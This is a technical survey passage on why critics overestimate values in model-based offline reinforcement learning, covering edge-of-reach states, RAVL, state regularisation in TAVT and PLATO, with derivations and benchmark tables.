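Suppose that two actions both lead to states worth 300, and that the model's mistakes make each look 20 better or 20 worse with equal probability. Neither estimate is biased, but the policy takes the action that looks better, so its estimated value is 10 too high on average, as with two noisy critic estimates. If every state offers such a choice, the overestimate b follows the rule b ← γ(b + 10) and approaches 990 when γ = 0.99, which is more than twice the highest return a robot earning 4 per step could get.

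Adding a second critic or generating more data gives little protection against the model's errors, because every target comes from the same fixed model. Picking a random ensemble member at each step helps to the extent that the members' mistakes differ, because the critic then learns an average over them. Following whichever member predicts the highest return makes the problem worse. *Towards Tractable Optimism in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) reports that an algorithm that does this tends to select the members whose predictions lie furthest from the ensemble's average.

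Even a good model does not rule the problem out. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that choose a policy with the help of a model and then use a model to estimate how much it gains. Such studies commonly justify these estimates by citing accuracy, stability, calibration or the use of separate data to train the evaluation model, but none of these is enough to exclude gains that do not exist, even when the data come from a randomised trial.

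*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) treats the same problem as a question of ranking. A learned model is exploitable if some policy π has a higher return than another policy π′ in the real environment but a lower return under the model. On large sets of policies, this is essentially unavoidable unless the model ranks all policies correctly or gives them all the same return. A weaker version of exploitation, which allows some tolerance, can be avoided if the planning horizon is short enough. The theorem shows that such a pair of policies exists, but not that training will find it, and measurements of how far predicted returns exceed real ones are mixed.

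- *GroundedDream* (2026) compares success rates of robot policies inside learned models with their success rates in a simulator. Two of the models overestimated success, most of all for the weaker policies. The suggested cause is that a model trained mainly on successful demonstrations remains optimistic when a policy strays from them, which would bias predictions upward even without any selection.
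- In *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning* (2026), predicted returns exceeded the received ones by about 2 with every planner, and by slightly more at longer horizons. A planner that follows the model's gradients, and so might be expected to exploit its errors, was hardly more optimistic than planners that sample actions at random. The researchers attribute the gap to the value function, which they had deliberately fitted towards the higher outcomes.
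- *Dream-MPC* (2026) found only small differences between predicted and actual returns on one task, swinging up a two-link pendulum, over 30 test episodes. The likely reasons are a short horizon and a new plan at every step.

The last two results come from planners that start each new plan from a real state, which limits how much a wrong prediction can affect them. An actor trained offline gets no such correction, because its critic has already learned the errors from the generated targets before the policy runs.

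## Generated states whose own values are never trained

A perfect dynamics model would stop wrongly predicted next states from distorting the Q-function, but offline training could still fail, because the critic may compute targets from states whose own values it never trains. Sims and colleagues call this the edge-of-reach problem and argue that it, more than model error, makes Q-values explode on the D4RL benchmark.

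### States that rollouts reach only at the last step

A k-step rollout passes through the states s₀, s₁, …, s_k and produces k transitions. Each state from s₀ to s_{k−1} starts a transition, so the critic updates a value there. The final state s_k appears only as the next state of the last transition, where its value helps set the target for s_{k−1} but is not itself updated.

Not training the value of a rollout's final state is usually harmless, because other rollouts pass through the same state, or a very similar one, at an earlier step. But rollouts begin at recorded states and last only k steps, so a policy can reach some states at step k but no sooner.

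Sims and colleagues define these states for a deterministic transition rule. Let ν₀ be the distribution of starting states, here the recorded ones, and let ρ_{t,π}(s) be the density of s among the states that policy π reaches at step t. For rollouts of length k, a state s is edge-of-reach if

- some policy π has ρ_{k,π}(s) > 0, and
- every policy π has ρ_{t,π}(s) = 0 at every earlier step t.

The second condition is stated for t = 1 to k − 1, but it must also cover t = 0, because the critic trains on the starting states. When the model's predictions are random, almost no state has a density of exactly zero, so a small threshold replaces zero. Since the definition covers every policy, generating more rollouts of the same length doesn't train these states' values.

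Their illustration has two rollouts, one ending in a state C and the other in a state D. With k = 3, the rollouts could be

E → F → G → C

A → B → C → D

C ends the first rollout, but the critic still trains a value there because C also starts the last transition of the second. D never starts a transition, so its value is never trained. Suppose the robot earns 4 at every step, so every true value is 400 at γ = 0.99, and the network's untrained output at D is 600. The target for C is then 4 + 0.99 × 600 = 598, and the targets for B and A are 596 and 594. The error also spreads to the first rollout, because the target for G depends on the value of C.

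Sims and colleagues prove that an error of ε at an edge-of-reach state s_k can increase the error at s_t by as much as γ^(k−t) ε. With five-step rollouts, 95 per cent of the error at s_k can reach the recorded starting state.

A single wrong output of 600 would shift the other values only once. Unlimited growth needs a feedback loop like the one for unrecorded actions, where raising a Q-value also raises its own target. Edge-of-reach states allow such a loop because, according to *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism*, their values can drift through the parameters they share with trained states. Suppose the network always gives D a value 5 per cent above C's. Each round of training then sets Q(C) to 4 + 0.99 × 1.05 × Q(C), which grows by about 4 per cent a round and passes 10¹⁰ within 450 rounds. If D's value is only 1 per cent above C's, Q(C)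 stops growing, but not until it reaches 40,000. D has no target of its own to pull its estimate back down, as a trained state would.

The actor makes the problem worse by steering rollouts towards D. Each rollout ends when it reaches D, so no reward from D ever corrects the estimate, however often the policy goes there.

### A two-dimensional test with exact dynamics

Sims and colleagues tested this explanation in an environment simple enough that the correct values are known. The state is a point in the plane, an action is a displacement, and the next state is s + a. Starting points come from a square between −2 and 2 on each axis, which stands in for the recorded states. A full episode lasts 30 steps, but training uses rollouts of 10. The agent trains on the true dynamics, so the shortened rollouts are the only difference from ordinary online training. If an action can move the point by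 at most m along each axis, nine steps can take it as far as 2 + 9m and ten steps as far as 2 + 10m. The edge-of-reach states therefore form a square frame of width m between these limits.

The policy improved for the first 25 epochs (rounds of generating data and training). Between epochs 25 and 160, it began to steer toward states and actions missing from its training data. After epoch 160, it reached the edge-of-reach states, and its performance collapsed while the Q-values grew without limit. The final policy steered toward an arbitrary edge-of-reach point regardless of the reward.

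They then repeated the run, replacing the critic's value with the correct one only at edge-of-reach states, and the policy learned the task. The replacement affected only 0.4 per cent of states over training. This share is probably low partly because correct values at those states give the policy no reason to go there, so a failing run would contain more of them. The comparison is the most direct evidence that untrained values cause the failure, since nothing else differs between the two runs. However, it comes from a single small environment, and the same repair cannot be made on a real task because it requires the true values.

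### Replacing the learned model with the simulator

On D4RL, where the correct values are unknown, Sims and colleagues instead removed the model error by replacing the learned dynamics model with the benchmark's simulator. They kept the rest of the procedure, including the short rollouts from recorded states.

Their main test case was MOBILE, a leading method from 2023 that lowers generated rewards where the members of the ensemble disagree about the Bellman target. With an exact simulator there is no disagreement, so the penalty is zero. The penalties of MOPO and similar methods are also zero, which makes all these methods the same procedure. The MOBILE results with the simulator therefore apply to all of them. The table gives normalised scores, averaged over six training runs, for MOBILE and for RAVL, the remedy that Sims and colleagues propose.

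| Dataset | MOBILE, learned model | MOBILE, simulator | RAVL, learned model | RAVL, simulator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah medium | 74.6 | 72.2 | 78.7 | 76.4 |
| HalfCheetah medium-replay | 71.7 | 72.2 | 74.9 | 77.3 |
| HalfCheetah medium-expert | 108.2 | 84.9 | 102.1 | 109.3 |
| Hopper medium | 106.6 | 17.2 | 90.6 | 101.6 |
| Hopper medium-replay | 103.9 | 71.5 | 103.1 | 101.1 |
| Hopper medium-expert | 112.6 | 6.1 | 110.1 | 107.2 |
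| Walker2d medium | 87.7 | 7.2 | 86.3 | 101.2 |
| Walker2d medium-replay | 89.9 | 7.9 | 83.0 | 86.4 |
| Walker2d medium-expert | 115.2 | 7.7 | 115.5 | 103.5 |

With exact dynamics, MOBILE's average over the nine datasets fell from 96.7 to 38.5. It collapsed on five of them and lost part of its score on two more, but it barely changed on HalfCheetah medium and medium-replay. (Sims and colleagues print the same score and spread for those two datasets, along with a fall of 7 per cent on medium, which would put that score near 69. One of the figures is probably a slip, but neither version is a collapse.)

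Sims and colleagues expect the problem to be worst where the recordings cover few states. This fits the Hopper results, which held up much better on the varied medium-replay data than on the other two datasets. But the Walker2d results collapsed on all three datasets, so coverage is at most part of the explanation.

A further experiment ran MOPO on Walker2d medium-expert, blending the learned model's predictions with the simulator's in varying proportions. MOPO failed as the predictions became more accurate, even with its penalty weight retuned.

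Replacing the learned model with the simulator removes both the model errors and the penalty, so it doesn't measure how much harm model errors would do on their own. It does show that correct predictions are not enough to keep the procedure stable. The procedure also fails with the learned model when only the penalty is removed. Q-values on Walker2d medium-expert then passed 10¹⁰, while an expert's discounted return is about 459.

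### Rewards too small to explain the Q-values

The usual explanation for this explosion was model exploitation, in which the policy finds places where the model wrongly predicts high rewards. At γ = 0.99, a Q-value of 10¹⁰ would need a reward of about 10⁸ at every step. Sims and colleagues compared the rewards that the agent collected in the learned model with the true rewards. The model's average reward per step was slightly below the true average on HalfCheetah medium (4.89 against 5.01) and Hopper medium-replay (2.37 against 2.44), and equal to it on Walker2d medium-expert (3.96).

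The argument also holds when the model predicts the wrong next states. A learned model, however inaccurate, defines its own environment. If every reward in that environment stays below 10, as the sampled rewards did, no policy can have a discounted return above 10 / (1 − 0.99) = 1,000 there. A critic that outputs 10¹⁰ is therefore wrong even about the learned environment, and at least seven of the ten orders of magnitude come from the critic's training.

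This reasoning works only for values above the limit. A critic that outputs 500 where the true value is 400 could be accurate for a faulty model, or it could be bootstrapping from an untrained state, and sampled rewards can't distinguish the two cases. Both problems occur together when a rollout ends in a physically impossible state that no earlier step can reach, because the model has made an error and the critic's value there is untrained.

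### Taking the lowest of several critics

RAVL (Reach-Aware Value Learning) drops the penalty on model uncertainty and changes the critic. It trains N critics and gives them all a target based on the lowest of their values at the next state:

Qⁿ(s, a) ← r + γ min_i Qⁱ(s′, π(s′)), for n = 1, …, N

Like the members of a dynamics ensemble, the critics agree on familiar states and differ on unfamiliar ones, so taking their minimum lowers the target more at unfamiliar states. If the critics' errors are independent and normally distributed, the lowest of ten is on average 1.54 standard deviations below the mean. Before discounting, this lowers the target by about 3 at a trained state where the standard deviation is 2, and by 77 at an edge-of-reach state where it is 50. Standard SAC already takes the lower of two critics, but that lowers the target by only 0.56 standard deviations, or 28 at the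 edge-of-reach state.

The deduction does not have to make D's value correct. In the earlier example, growth starts only when D's value exceeds C's by more than about 1 per cent (a ratio of 1/γ). If the lowest critic gives D a value no higher than C's, the value of C settles at 400 or less. The method can still fail if all the critics make the same mistake. If they overrate D by about 200, with a spread of only 50, the lowest of ten is still 123 too high. RAVL therefore adds a training term that keeps the critics from becoming too similar, taken from EDAC, a 2021 method that does not use a dynamics model.

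In the two-dimensional environment, the critics' values varied much more at edge-of-reach states than elsewhere, and RAVL performed about as well as the run with corrected values. On the nine D4RL datasets in the table, RAVL averaged 96.0 with the simulator and 93.8 with the learned model. Sims and colleagues retuned the weight of RAVL's diversity term for the simulator runs, but MOBILE had no equivalent setting to tune because its penalty was zero at any weight. The comparison between the two therefore slightly favours RAVL.

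### Why the same rule penalises states in one method and actions in another

EDAC also takes the minimum over an ensemble, but with a different effect. A Bellman target is reliable only if the critic has trained on the pair (s′, a′) that the target uses, unless the episode ends at s′. Sims and colleagues split this requirement into two conditions. The next state s′ must resemble states that start transitions in the training data, and the action a′ must resemble the actions that the data contain for such states.

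Methods that train only on recordings mostly break the condition on actions, as in the example of the unrecorded lunge. They rarely break the condition on states, because a recorded episode runs from beginning to end, so nearly every s′ is also the start of the next transition. EDAC's minimum therefore mostly lowers the values of unrecorded actions, which keeps the policy close to the recorded behaviour.

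In a model-based method, the current or a recent policy chose the rollout actions, so a′ is usually familiar. But the condition on states fails, because short rollouts end in states from which no transition starts. RAVL's minimum therefore mostly lowers the values of unfamiliar states. The policy can act quite differently from the recorded behaviour, as long as it stays among states that rollouts reach before their last step.

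The scores with learned models only partly support this advantage. RAVL beats EDAC by 12.8 points on HalfCheetah medium and 13.6 on HalfCheetah medium-replay. Its average over all twelve datasets, including the random ones, is only slightly higher (77.3 against 76.0), because EDAC is ahead on Hopper medium (101.6 against 90.6) and on two of the Walker2d datasets. MOBILE averages 80.0. Training 100 critics instead of two adds about 1 per cent to RAVL's running time. RAVL needs about a third as many epochs as MOBILE, except on the medium-expert datasets.

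### Untrained values or model error

Sims and colleagues conclude that earlier methods worked largely by accident. A penalty on model uncertainty is highest far from the recordings, where edge-of-reach states also tend to lie, so it lowers their values too. As evidence, they report that MOPO's penalty correlates with the variance of RAVL's critics, with coefficients of 0.49 on Hopper medium-replay, 0.43 on Walker2d medium-expert and 0.27 on HalfCheetah medium. Even the strongest of these correlations explains only about a quarter of the variation, so the penalty must also respond to something else, probably model error.

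There is a strong case that untrained values are the main problem in D4RL locomotion with short rollouts, because the learned models there are already very accurate. Sims and colleagues acknowledge this and add that untrained values and model error could occur together elsewhere. Their results on V-D4RL, where the agent sees camera images instead of joint angles, suggest that they do. RAVL scored better there with the original penalty on model uncertainty than without it. The combination averaged 37.6, against 35.5 for the underlying method with only the penalty. The gain came mostly from one dataset, Walker medium, and scores varied widely between runs.

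Later experiments support the mechanism with a different algorithm. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* describes an agent that trains without penalties on long rollouts, which end when the ensemble disagrees too much. The agent averaged 80.1 on D4RL locomotion with the cut-off at the highest disagreement found on the recorded data, but only 22.5 with a stricter cut-off at the 90th percentile. Across all its benchmarks, the stricter cut-off reduced scores to 5 or less on 16 datasets, where the Q-values were far too high. Because this cut-off keeps only the predictions on which the ensemble agrees best, the training data should have been more accurate. The shorter rollouts therefore probably caused the collapse, rather than model error.

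In the same work, however, the agent scored only 54.2 on Hopper medium even with long rollouts. Adding a penalty on model uncertainty raised the score to 105.8. The penalty may have limited model errors or lowered the remaining untrained values. Across the twelve locomotion datasets, small penalties left the average score at about 80.

Liu, Fang and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Score-based Models for Generating Penalization in Model-based Offline Reinforcement Learning*, accept the finding but look for the main difficulty elsewhere. They cite the edge-of-reach problem as a sign that bottlenecks in this field can be hard to spot, and propose another one, which they call cliffs. These are regions where the density of the recorded data changes abruptly and existing penalties misjudge the uncertainty.

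Model error also matters more once rollouts are long enough to avoid most untrained values. *ADM-V2* (Lin et al., 2026) generates full-episode rollouts and reports that other dynamics models degrade at that length because their errors accumulate. *Scalable Offline Model-Based RL with Action Chunks* (Park et al., 2026) addresses long tasks with up to 100 million recorded transitions. Even with that much data, it chooses among actions sampled from a model of the recorded behaviour, so that the policy cannot exploit the dynamics model's errors by taking unfamiliar actions.

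## Mixing generated and recorded next states: state regularisation in TAVT

State regularisation changes the model's predicted next state before the critic uses it, whereas longer rollouts and more cautious critics leave that state unchanged. Kim and colleagues introduced the rule as one part of Task-Aware Virtual Training (TAVT), which they presented at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML) in July 2025. TAVT generates transitions for tasks that the agent has never faced, one step at a time from recorded states.

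### Virtual tasks

TAVT is a method for meta-reinforcement learning, which trains an agent on a family of related tasks so that it can adapt quickly to a new one. The tasks have the same states and actions but differ in their rewards, their dynamics or both. The most important environment here is Walker-Mass-OOD, where the robot always has to run forward and each task scales its body mass by a different multiplier. The training multipliers lie between 0 and 0.5 or between 3 and 3.5. The test multipliers are 0.75, 1.25, 1.75, 2.25 and 2.75, which all fall between the two training ranges. Hopper-Mass-OOD applies the same multipliers to the one-legged Hopper.

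The agent does not observe the multiplier. An encoder network takes a batch of transitions from the current task and outputs a task latent z, ten numbers that summarise the task. The actor and critic receive z as an extra input, so the critic computes Q(s, a, z). In a test task, the agent explores for two episodes, encodes the transitions it collected and runs a final episode using the resulting latent. If the policy is trained only on the latents of very light and very heavy robots, it is never trained on the latents in between.

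TAVT supplies that practice by inventing virtual tasks. It takes the latents of M randomly chosen training tasks and combines them:

z^α = α₁z¹ + α₂z² + … + α_M z^M

The random weights add up to 1. In the mass environments M is 3, and by default each weight can range from −1/3 to 5/3, so some virtual latents fall outside the range of the training latents. If latents varied linearly with mass, equal weights on robots with multipliers 0.2, 0.4 and 3.2 would give a virtual robot with a multiplier of about 1.27.

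Combining latents in this way only makes sense if nearby latents represent similar tasks. The encoder's training loss therefore pushes the distance between two latents toward a bisimulation metric, which measures how much two tasks differ in their rewards and next states for the same states and actions. Plots of the learned latents show the walking robots ordered by mass, including test robots the encoder never trained on.

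Some virtual tasks may still correspond to no physically possible robot. If latents are linear in mass, as before, with the light robots at 0.25 and the heavy ones at 3.25, about 12 per cent of the random combinations would have a negative mass. Real latents need not be linear, but no experiment in any environment could correct the Q-values of a physically impossible task.

A decoder network turns a virtual latent z^α into training data by predicting a reward r̂ and a next state ŝ′ from the latent and a recorded state and action. For training tasks, the decoder learns from recorded outcomes. Virtual tasks have no recorded outcomes, so TAVT uses two indirect tests. The encoder should recover z^α from the generated transitions, and a discriminator network, trained to tell generated transitions from real ones, should be unable to do so. A transition can pass both tests and still be wrong about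 the state the robot would reach. Kim and colleagues checked the decoder against real transitions from the test tasks and found smaller errors than in versions of TAVT with a component removed, but these errors could still be large enough to mislead a critic whose Q-values change sharply with the state.

Virtual tasks come from an earlier method, LDM (latent dynamics mixture, 2021), which combines latents with the same formula. LDM generates only rewards for its virtual tasks, which is enough if the tasks differ only in the goal the robot should reach. But if the robot's body changes, for example by becoming heavier, the same action leads to a different next state, which LDM does not generate. Kim and colleagues report that LDM failed to adapt in both mass environments. TAVT also generates the next state, so it can represent a change in dynamics, but this exposes the critic to errors in the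 generated states.

### Why interaction does not correct the virtual values

TAVT learns online. In each round of training on the mass environments, it samples 16 training tasks and runs five episodes in each, two to explore and three with the current policy. Data from these episodes corrects the critic where it overestimates an action's value in a training task.

No such correction exists for a virtual task, because TAVT never runs one in the simulator. A virtual transition combines a recorded state and action with a generated reward and next state. The critic's loss is its error on real transitions plus a weighted error on virtual ones. The weight is 1 on Walker-Mass-OOD but only 0.1 on Hopper-Mass-OOD, where the lower weight limits the damage from virtual transitions.

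The exploration episodes do not fill this gap either. The agent explores using virtual latents, switching to a new one every 20 steps, but it acts in the body of a training robot, so the recorded states come from that robot. TAVT also keeps the exploration data separate and uses them for the encoder, while the critic trains on episodes run with the current policy.

The critic's values for virtual tasks are thus in a similar position to those of an offline critic. They are corrected only indirectly, when training on real tasks changes the weights that all tasks share. Kim and colleagues also make this comparison, describing overestimation as a common problem in offline learning and attributing it here to inaccuracies in the decoder.

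The one-step rollouts create a further problem that TAVT does not discuss. Every virtual transition starts from a recorded state, never from a generated one. Unless a generated next state closely resembles a recorded state, it is therefore an edge-of-reach state with k = 1, and the critic's value there for the virtual task is never trained.

### The mixing rule as a penalty

State regularisation replaces the generated next state with a weighted average:

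s′_reg = ε_reg ŝ′ + (1 − ε_reg) s′

Both states on the right follow from the same recorded state s and action a. The recorded state s′ is the one the training robot reached, and ŝ′ is the one the decoder predicts the virtual robot would reach. If a knee turns at 2.0 radians per second in s′ and at 3.0 in ŝ′, then with ε_reg = 0.1 the critic receives a speed of 2.1. The transition still uses the generated reward, r̂.

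The coefficient ε_reg sets how much of the virtual task's own dynamics the critic trains on. When ε_reg = 1, the critic trains on the decoder's prediction unchanged. When ε_reg = 0, it trains on a generated reward and a recorded next state, the same kind of virtual transition that LDM produces.

Kim and colleagues give no formula for the effect on the Bellman target, but one follows if the critic is roughly linear between the two states. Let V(s) be the critic's value for the action that the policy takes in s in the virtual task. Then V(s′_reg) = ε_reg V(ŝ′) + (1 − ε_reg) V(s′), and the target becomes

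r̂ + γ V(s′_reg) = r̂ + γ V(ŝ′) − γ (1 − ε_reg) [V(ŝ′) − V(s′)]

Mixing subtracts a fraction of the gap between the estimated values of the generated and recorded states from the ordinary generated target. With γ = 0.99 and ε_reg = 0.1, that fraction is 89 per cent. Mixing therefore acts as a penalty only when the generated state has the higher estimated value, and raises the target when that value is lower. Penalties on state values, by contrast, lower the estimate at unfamiliar states whatever the recorded outcome was.

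State regularisation can raise or lower value estimates, but it can still reduce an upward bias because that bias comes from the policy favouring actions whose values are overestimated. In the earlier example, where both actions lead to states worth 300, random errors of 20 in either direction built up an overestimate of 990. If the recorded next states are also worth 300, mixing with ε_reg = 0.1 reduces the errors to 2 and the overestimate to 99.

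Mixing should also make the target rely less on untrained values. The recorded state s′ is nearly always the start of the next recorded transition, and TAVT starts its virtual transitions from states in the same recordings, so the critic learns virtual-task values near s′. A small ε_reg therefore moves the state in the target from an untrained region towards a trained one. However, the critic still evaluates the action that the policy would take there in the virtual task, and the recordings may not contain that action.

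The linear formula fails where the critic's value changes most sharply. If the recorded robot falls and the generated one stays upright, V(s′) may be 0 and V(ŝ′) 300. The linear formula gives the mixed state a value of 30, but a critic with a sharp drop at the point of falling would return a value close to 0 or 300, depending on which side of the drop the mixed state lies. The critic loss that Kim and colleagues give has no term for the end of an episode, so the loss alone doesn't show how TAVT treats this case.

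### The recorded state belongs to another task

Mixing replaces some of the decoder's error with an error of a different kind, because the recorded next state shows what happened to a robot with the wrong mass. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that the correct next state for the virtual robot is worth 50. The decoder's state is worth 80 and the recorded one 48. Under the linear approximation, the error in the value is

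ε_reg (80 − 50) + (1 − ε_reg) (48 − 50)

This gives an error of +30 at ε_reg = 1, +1.2 at 0.1 and −2 at 0. The errors at 1 and 0 have opposite signs, so a small share of the generated state works best here, and they would cancel exactly at ε_reg = 0.0625.

The result depends heavily on how close the training robot is to the virtual one. In the table below, the true value stays at 50 and the generated value at 80, and only the value of the recorded state changes.

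| Value of recorded state | Error at ε_reg = 1 | Error at 0.5 | Error at 0.1 | Error at 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 48 | +30 | +14 | +1.2 | −2 |
| 40 | +30 | +10 | −6 | −10 |
| 20 | +30 | 0 | −24 | −30 |
| 70 | +30 | +25 | +21 | +20 |

When the recorded state is worth only 20, a coefficient of 0.1 turns an overestimate of 30 into an underestimate of 24. In the last row, the recorded robot did better than the virtual one could. For example, a light robot might recover from a stumble that would topple a heavier one. Mixing can then do little to reduce the overestimate, since most of what remains comes from real data about a different robot.

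A slightly more general calculation shows what a good coefficient depends on. Let the decoder's errors in value be random, with an average of zero and a standard deviation σ, and let the recorded state's value be wrong by a fixed amount d. The mean squared error of the mixture is ε_reg²σ² + (1 − ε_reg)²d², which is smallest at

ε_reg = d² / (d² + σ²)

A best value of 0.1 would mean that σ is three times d, so the decoder's typical error is three times the error from using the wrong robot. If the two tasks have identical dynamics, d is 0 and so is the best coefficient. With a more accurate decoder or a wider range of robots, the best coefficient would be larger. A coefficient that works on one family of tasks may therefore not suit another.

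In the mass environments, d should not be negligible. For a virtual multiplier of 1.75, the recordings come from robots with multipliers around 0.25 or 3.25. The same force accelerates the lighter robot seven times as much as the virtual one, and the heavier robot about half as much. The difference stays manageable because both next states are one time step away from the same starting point. Positions barely change in that time, although velocities can.

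However, the small differences add up in the critic. With ε_reg = 0.1, the critic's targets for a virtual robot follow dynamics that are 90% a training robot's and 10% the virtual robot's. The Q-values therefore estimate the return from running with blended dynamics that no recorded or virtual robot has.

### The experiments with body mass

Kim and colleagues compared values of ε_reg in both mass environments, training five agents with different random seeds for each setting. On Walker-Mass-OOD they plotted the critic's loss on virtual tasks and its estimation bias on the test tasks. They plotted the average return on the test tasks for both environments. (One passage of their text refers to the return plots when it discusses loss and bias, but the captions make clear which plots are which.)

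Setting ε_reg = 0.1 gave the best return in both environments. On Walker-Mass-OOD, it also gave the lowest critic loss and substantially reduced the bias. Using the generated next state unchanged (ε_reg = 1) led to a higher loss and a larger bias. The text covers only these two values and does not quantify the differences.

The returns are the most useful of the three results, because they are measured directly in the simulator and show that unmixed next states reduce performance. The critic loss adds little, because it is a squared error and tends to grow with the Q-values. It may be lower at 0.1 only because the Q-values are lower.

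The size of the bias is hard to interpret because, in both mass environments, TAVT multiplies rewards by 5 before training the critic, which puts the critic's values on a scale five times that of the actual returns. The bias is defined as Q-values minus average returns, with no mention of a correction for this scaling. Without one, even a perfect critic would appear to overestimate a policy's return fivefold. A missing correction would not explain the ordering of the settings, though. It would make the apparent bias larger for the policy with the higher return, but the agent with ε_reg = 0.1 had both the higher return and the smaller bias.

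Other comparisons in the same work support the use of virtual tasks in general. On Walker-Mass-OOD, TAVT came close to the performance of a version that had also trained on the test tasks, which serves as an upper limit. Removing virtual tasks altogether reduced the return, so virtual transitions evidently help even when nine-tenths of each next state comes from the recordings. But the encoder and the actor also trained without virtual tasks in that comparison, so it does not show how much the critic gained from generated next states.

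The appendix lists a coefficient of 0.1 for all the environments built on the MuJoCo physics simulator and leaves the entry blank for MetaWorld, a set of robot-arm tasks. But according to the description of the training procedure, the rule applies only where the dynamics vary, as in the two mass environments. This is sensible because in the other ten environments only the goal, direction or target speed changes, so the recorded next state is already correct for the virtual task.

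### What the experiments leave open

The most informative missing result is for ε_reg = 0, which neither the text nor the appendix discusses, and the reported results don't settle whether the decoder's state predictions help the critic. If a critic trained only on recorded next states did as well as one trained at 0.1, the predictions would contribute nothing to the critic, and TAVT's advantage in the mass environments would come from its better task latents and generated rewards. If 0.1 were clearly better, a small share of the generated state would carry useful information about the new dynamics.

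LDM also generates only rewards, but its failure doesn't settle the matter because it could have several causes. LDM uses a different encoder and a different reinforcement-learning algorithm, which learns only from data collected by the current policy.

The experiments also vary only the next state, and every setting uses the same kind of generated reward. They therefore support the claim that next-state errors matter, but not the claim that reward errors have minimal impact. Testing the second claim would require a run with recorded rewards and generated next states, to see whether the bias changes.

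The two kinds of error are also physically linked. In the mass environments, much of the reward is for forward speed, which depends on how the body moves during the step. A virtual transition at ε_reg = 0.1 combines the reward for the virtual robot's movement with a next state that mostly reflects the training robot's movement. If the virtual robot moves faster, the critic's target combines the reward for a fast step with the value of a slower next state.

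Averaging two possible states can also produce an impossible one. For example, a straight leg of length 1 with its foot on the floor has its hip at a height of 1 when vertical and 0.5 when leaning by 60 degrees. Averaging the two postures gives a hip height of 0.75 and a lean of 30 degrees, which puts the foot 0.12 below the floor. The violation should be far smaller in TAVT because the two next states are only one step from a shared starting state. It would matter mainly around foot contacts, where small differences in position change the forces abruptly.

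A final weakness is that TAVT uses the same ε_reg for every transition, regardless of how accurate the decoder is for a particular state or how far the virtual task lies from the training task that supplied the recording. The calculation above suggests ε_reg should depend on both. TAVT has no ensemble whose disagreement could indicate where the decoder is unreliable, so it gives good and bad predictions the same weight. Kim and colleagues discuss training time, memory use and the number of settings to tune as limitations, but not the mixing rule.

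### Keeping generated transitions out of the critic

*Pessimistic Latent Task-aware Optimization for Robust Offline Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (Jeong, Shin and colleagues, 2026) uses a stricter remedy, keeping generated transitions out of the critic's training altogether. Its method, PLATO, learns fully offline from a fixed dataset for each of 20 training tasks and targets test tasks beyond the range of the training tasks.

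PLATO creates unfamiliar tasks by pushing each training latent away from the centre of the latents in its batch. Latents farther from the centre move more, and one at twice the average distance moves four times as far as one at the average distance. An ensemble of ten decoders then uses the pushed latent to generate a rollout of two to five steps from a recorded state. The actor trains on both recorded and generated states, but by default the critic's Bellman targets use only recorded transitions.

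A theorem about critics trained on mixed data motivates this choice. Let a share m of the critic's transitions come from a model. Let ε_P be the largest total-variation distance between the model's next-state distribution and the true one, which is the largest difference in the probability that they assign to any set of next states. Jeong and colleagues prove that for some combinations of true dynamics and model, the critic's largest error is at least

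γ m ε_P / (1 − γ)

minus an amount that reflects the limited recorded data. The proof compares a single Bellman update on the mixed data with a correct one. The two differ by at most γ m ε_P times the highest state value, and for a badly chosen model they differ by exactly that much. Let D be the resulting gap and E the critic's final error. Bootstrapping can offset at most γE of the gap, so E ≥ D − γE, which means that E ≥ D / (1 + γ). Since state values can be as high as r_max / (1 − γ), the full bound is

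γ m ε_P r_max / [(1 + γ)(1 − γ)]

and the shorter form drops the constant r_max / (1 + γ). With γ = 0.99, rewards of up to 4, half the data generated and ε_P = 0.1, the full bound is about 10, on a scale where the highest possible value is 400.

The theorem bounds only the worst-case error, as Jeong and colleagues state explicitly. They accept that mixing works well when the model is accurate, as in MOPO, but argue that PLATO is different because it queries the decoders at latents not seen in training. The theorem also bounds the size of the error and not its direction, so it does not predict overestimation in particular.

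The theorem applies only partly to state regularisation. Training on a mixture of generated and recorded transitions averages the values of their next states, and for a linear critic, averaging the states themselves gives the same target. The coefficient ε_reg therefore corresponds to the share m, and lowering it from 1 to 0.1 cuts the worst-case contribution of decoder error tenfold. But the theorem assumes that the remaining transitions are correct for the task. In TAVT they come from a different robot, which adds an error that grows as ε_reg falls.

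The same assumption limits what the theorem proves about PLATO. No recorded transition exists for a pushed latent, so a critic trained only on recorded transitions has no targets there. Its values at pushed latents are extrapolated from the training latents, yet the actor is still trained to choose actions with high values there. Training only on recorded transitions keeps wrong next states out of the Bellman targets, but it doesn't make the extrapolated values accurate.

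PLATO reduces the effect of unreliable rollouts on the actor by weighting each generated step by 1 / (1 + λu), where u is the disagreement between the decoders and λ is a constant. On Hopper-Friction, where the tasks differ in ground friction, the average disagreement was 0.000067 on training tasks and 13 times higher, 0.00088, on held-out ones. With the λ of 5 used in that environment, both weights round to 1.00. The weight can matter only if training rollouts produce far more disagreement than the held-out tasks did. Training rollouts may do so, because removing the weight lowered returns in all six environments where Jeong and colleagues tried it.

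The more relevant ablation also trained the critic on generated transitions, which corresponds to ε_reg = 1. Over five runs per environment, this version had lower returns than the default in all six environments, with the largest gaps where the dynamics varied between tasks. Like the TAVT experiments, this result indicates that unmixed predictions of unfamiliar dynamics are bad training data for a critic. Jeong and colleagues measured returns but not Q-value bias, so overestimation is a plausible but undemonstrated cause. They also did not try mixing generated and recorded next states, so the ablation cannot show whether a small generated share would have been better than none.

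PLATO's results on the four families with varying dynamics show how much a policy can gain without any generated data in the critic. The table gives the average return on held-out tasks, not D4RL scores, and the standard deviation across runs. CSRO is an offline method that shares PLATO's encoder objective and uses no generated transitions. MerPO trains its critic on generated transitions, but with a conservative penalty.

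| Task family | CSRO | MerPO | PLATO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper, varying mass | 494 ± 59 | 516 ± 24 | 508 ± 26 |
| Hopper, varying friction | 358 ± 48 | 329 ± 27 | 369 ± 29 |
| Walker, varying mass | 315 ± 66 | 328 ± 47 | 401 ± 54 |
| Walker, varying friction | 361 ± 80 | 464 ± 31 | 649 ± 27 |

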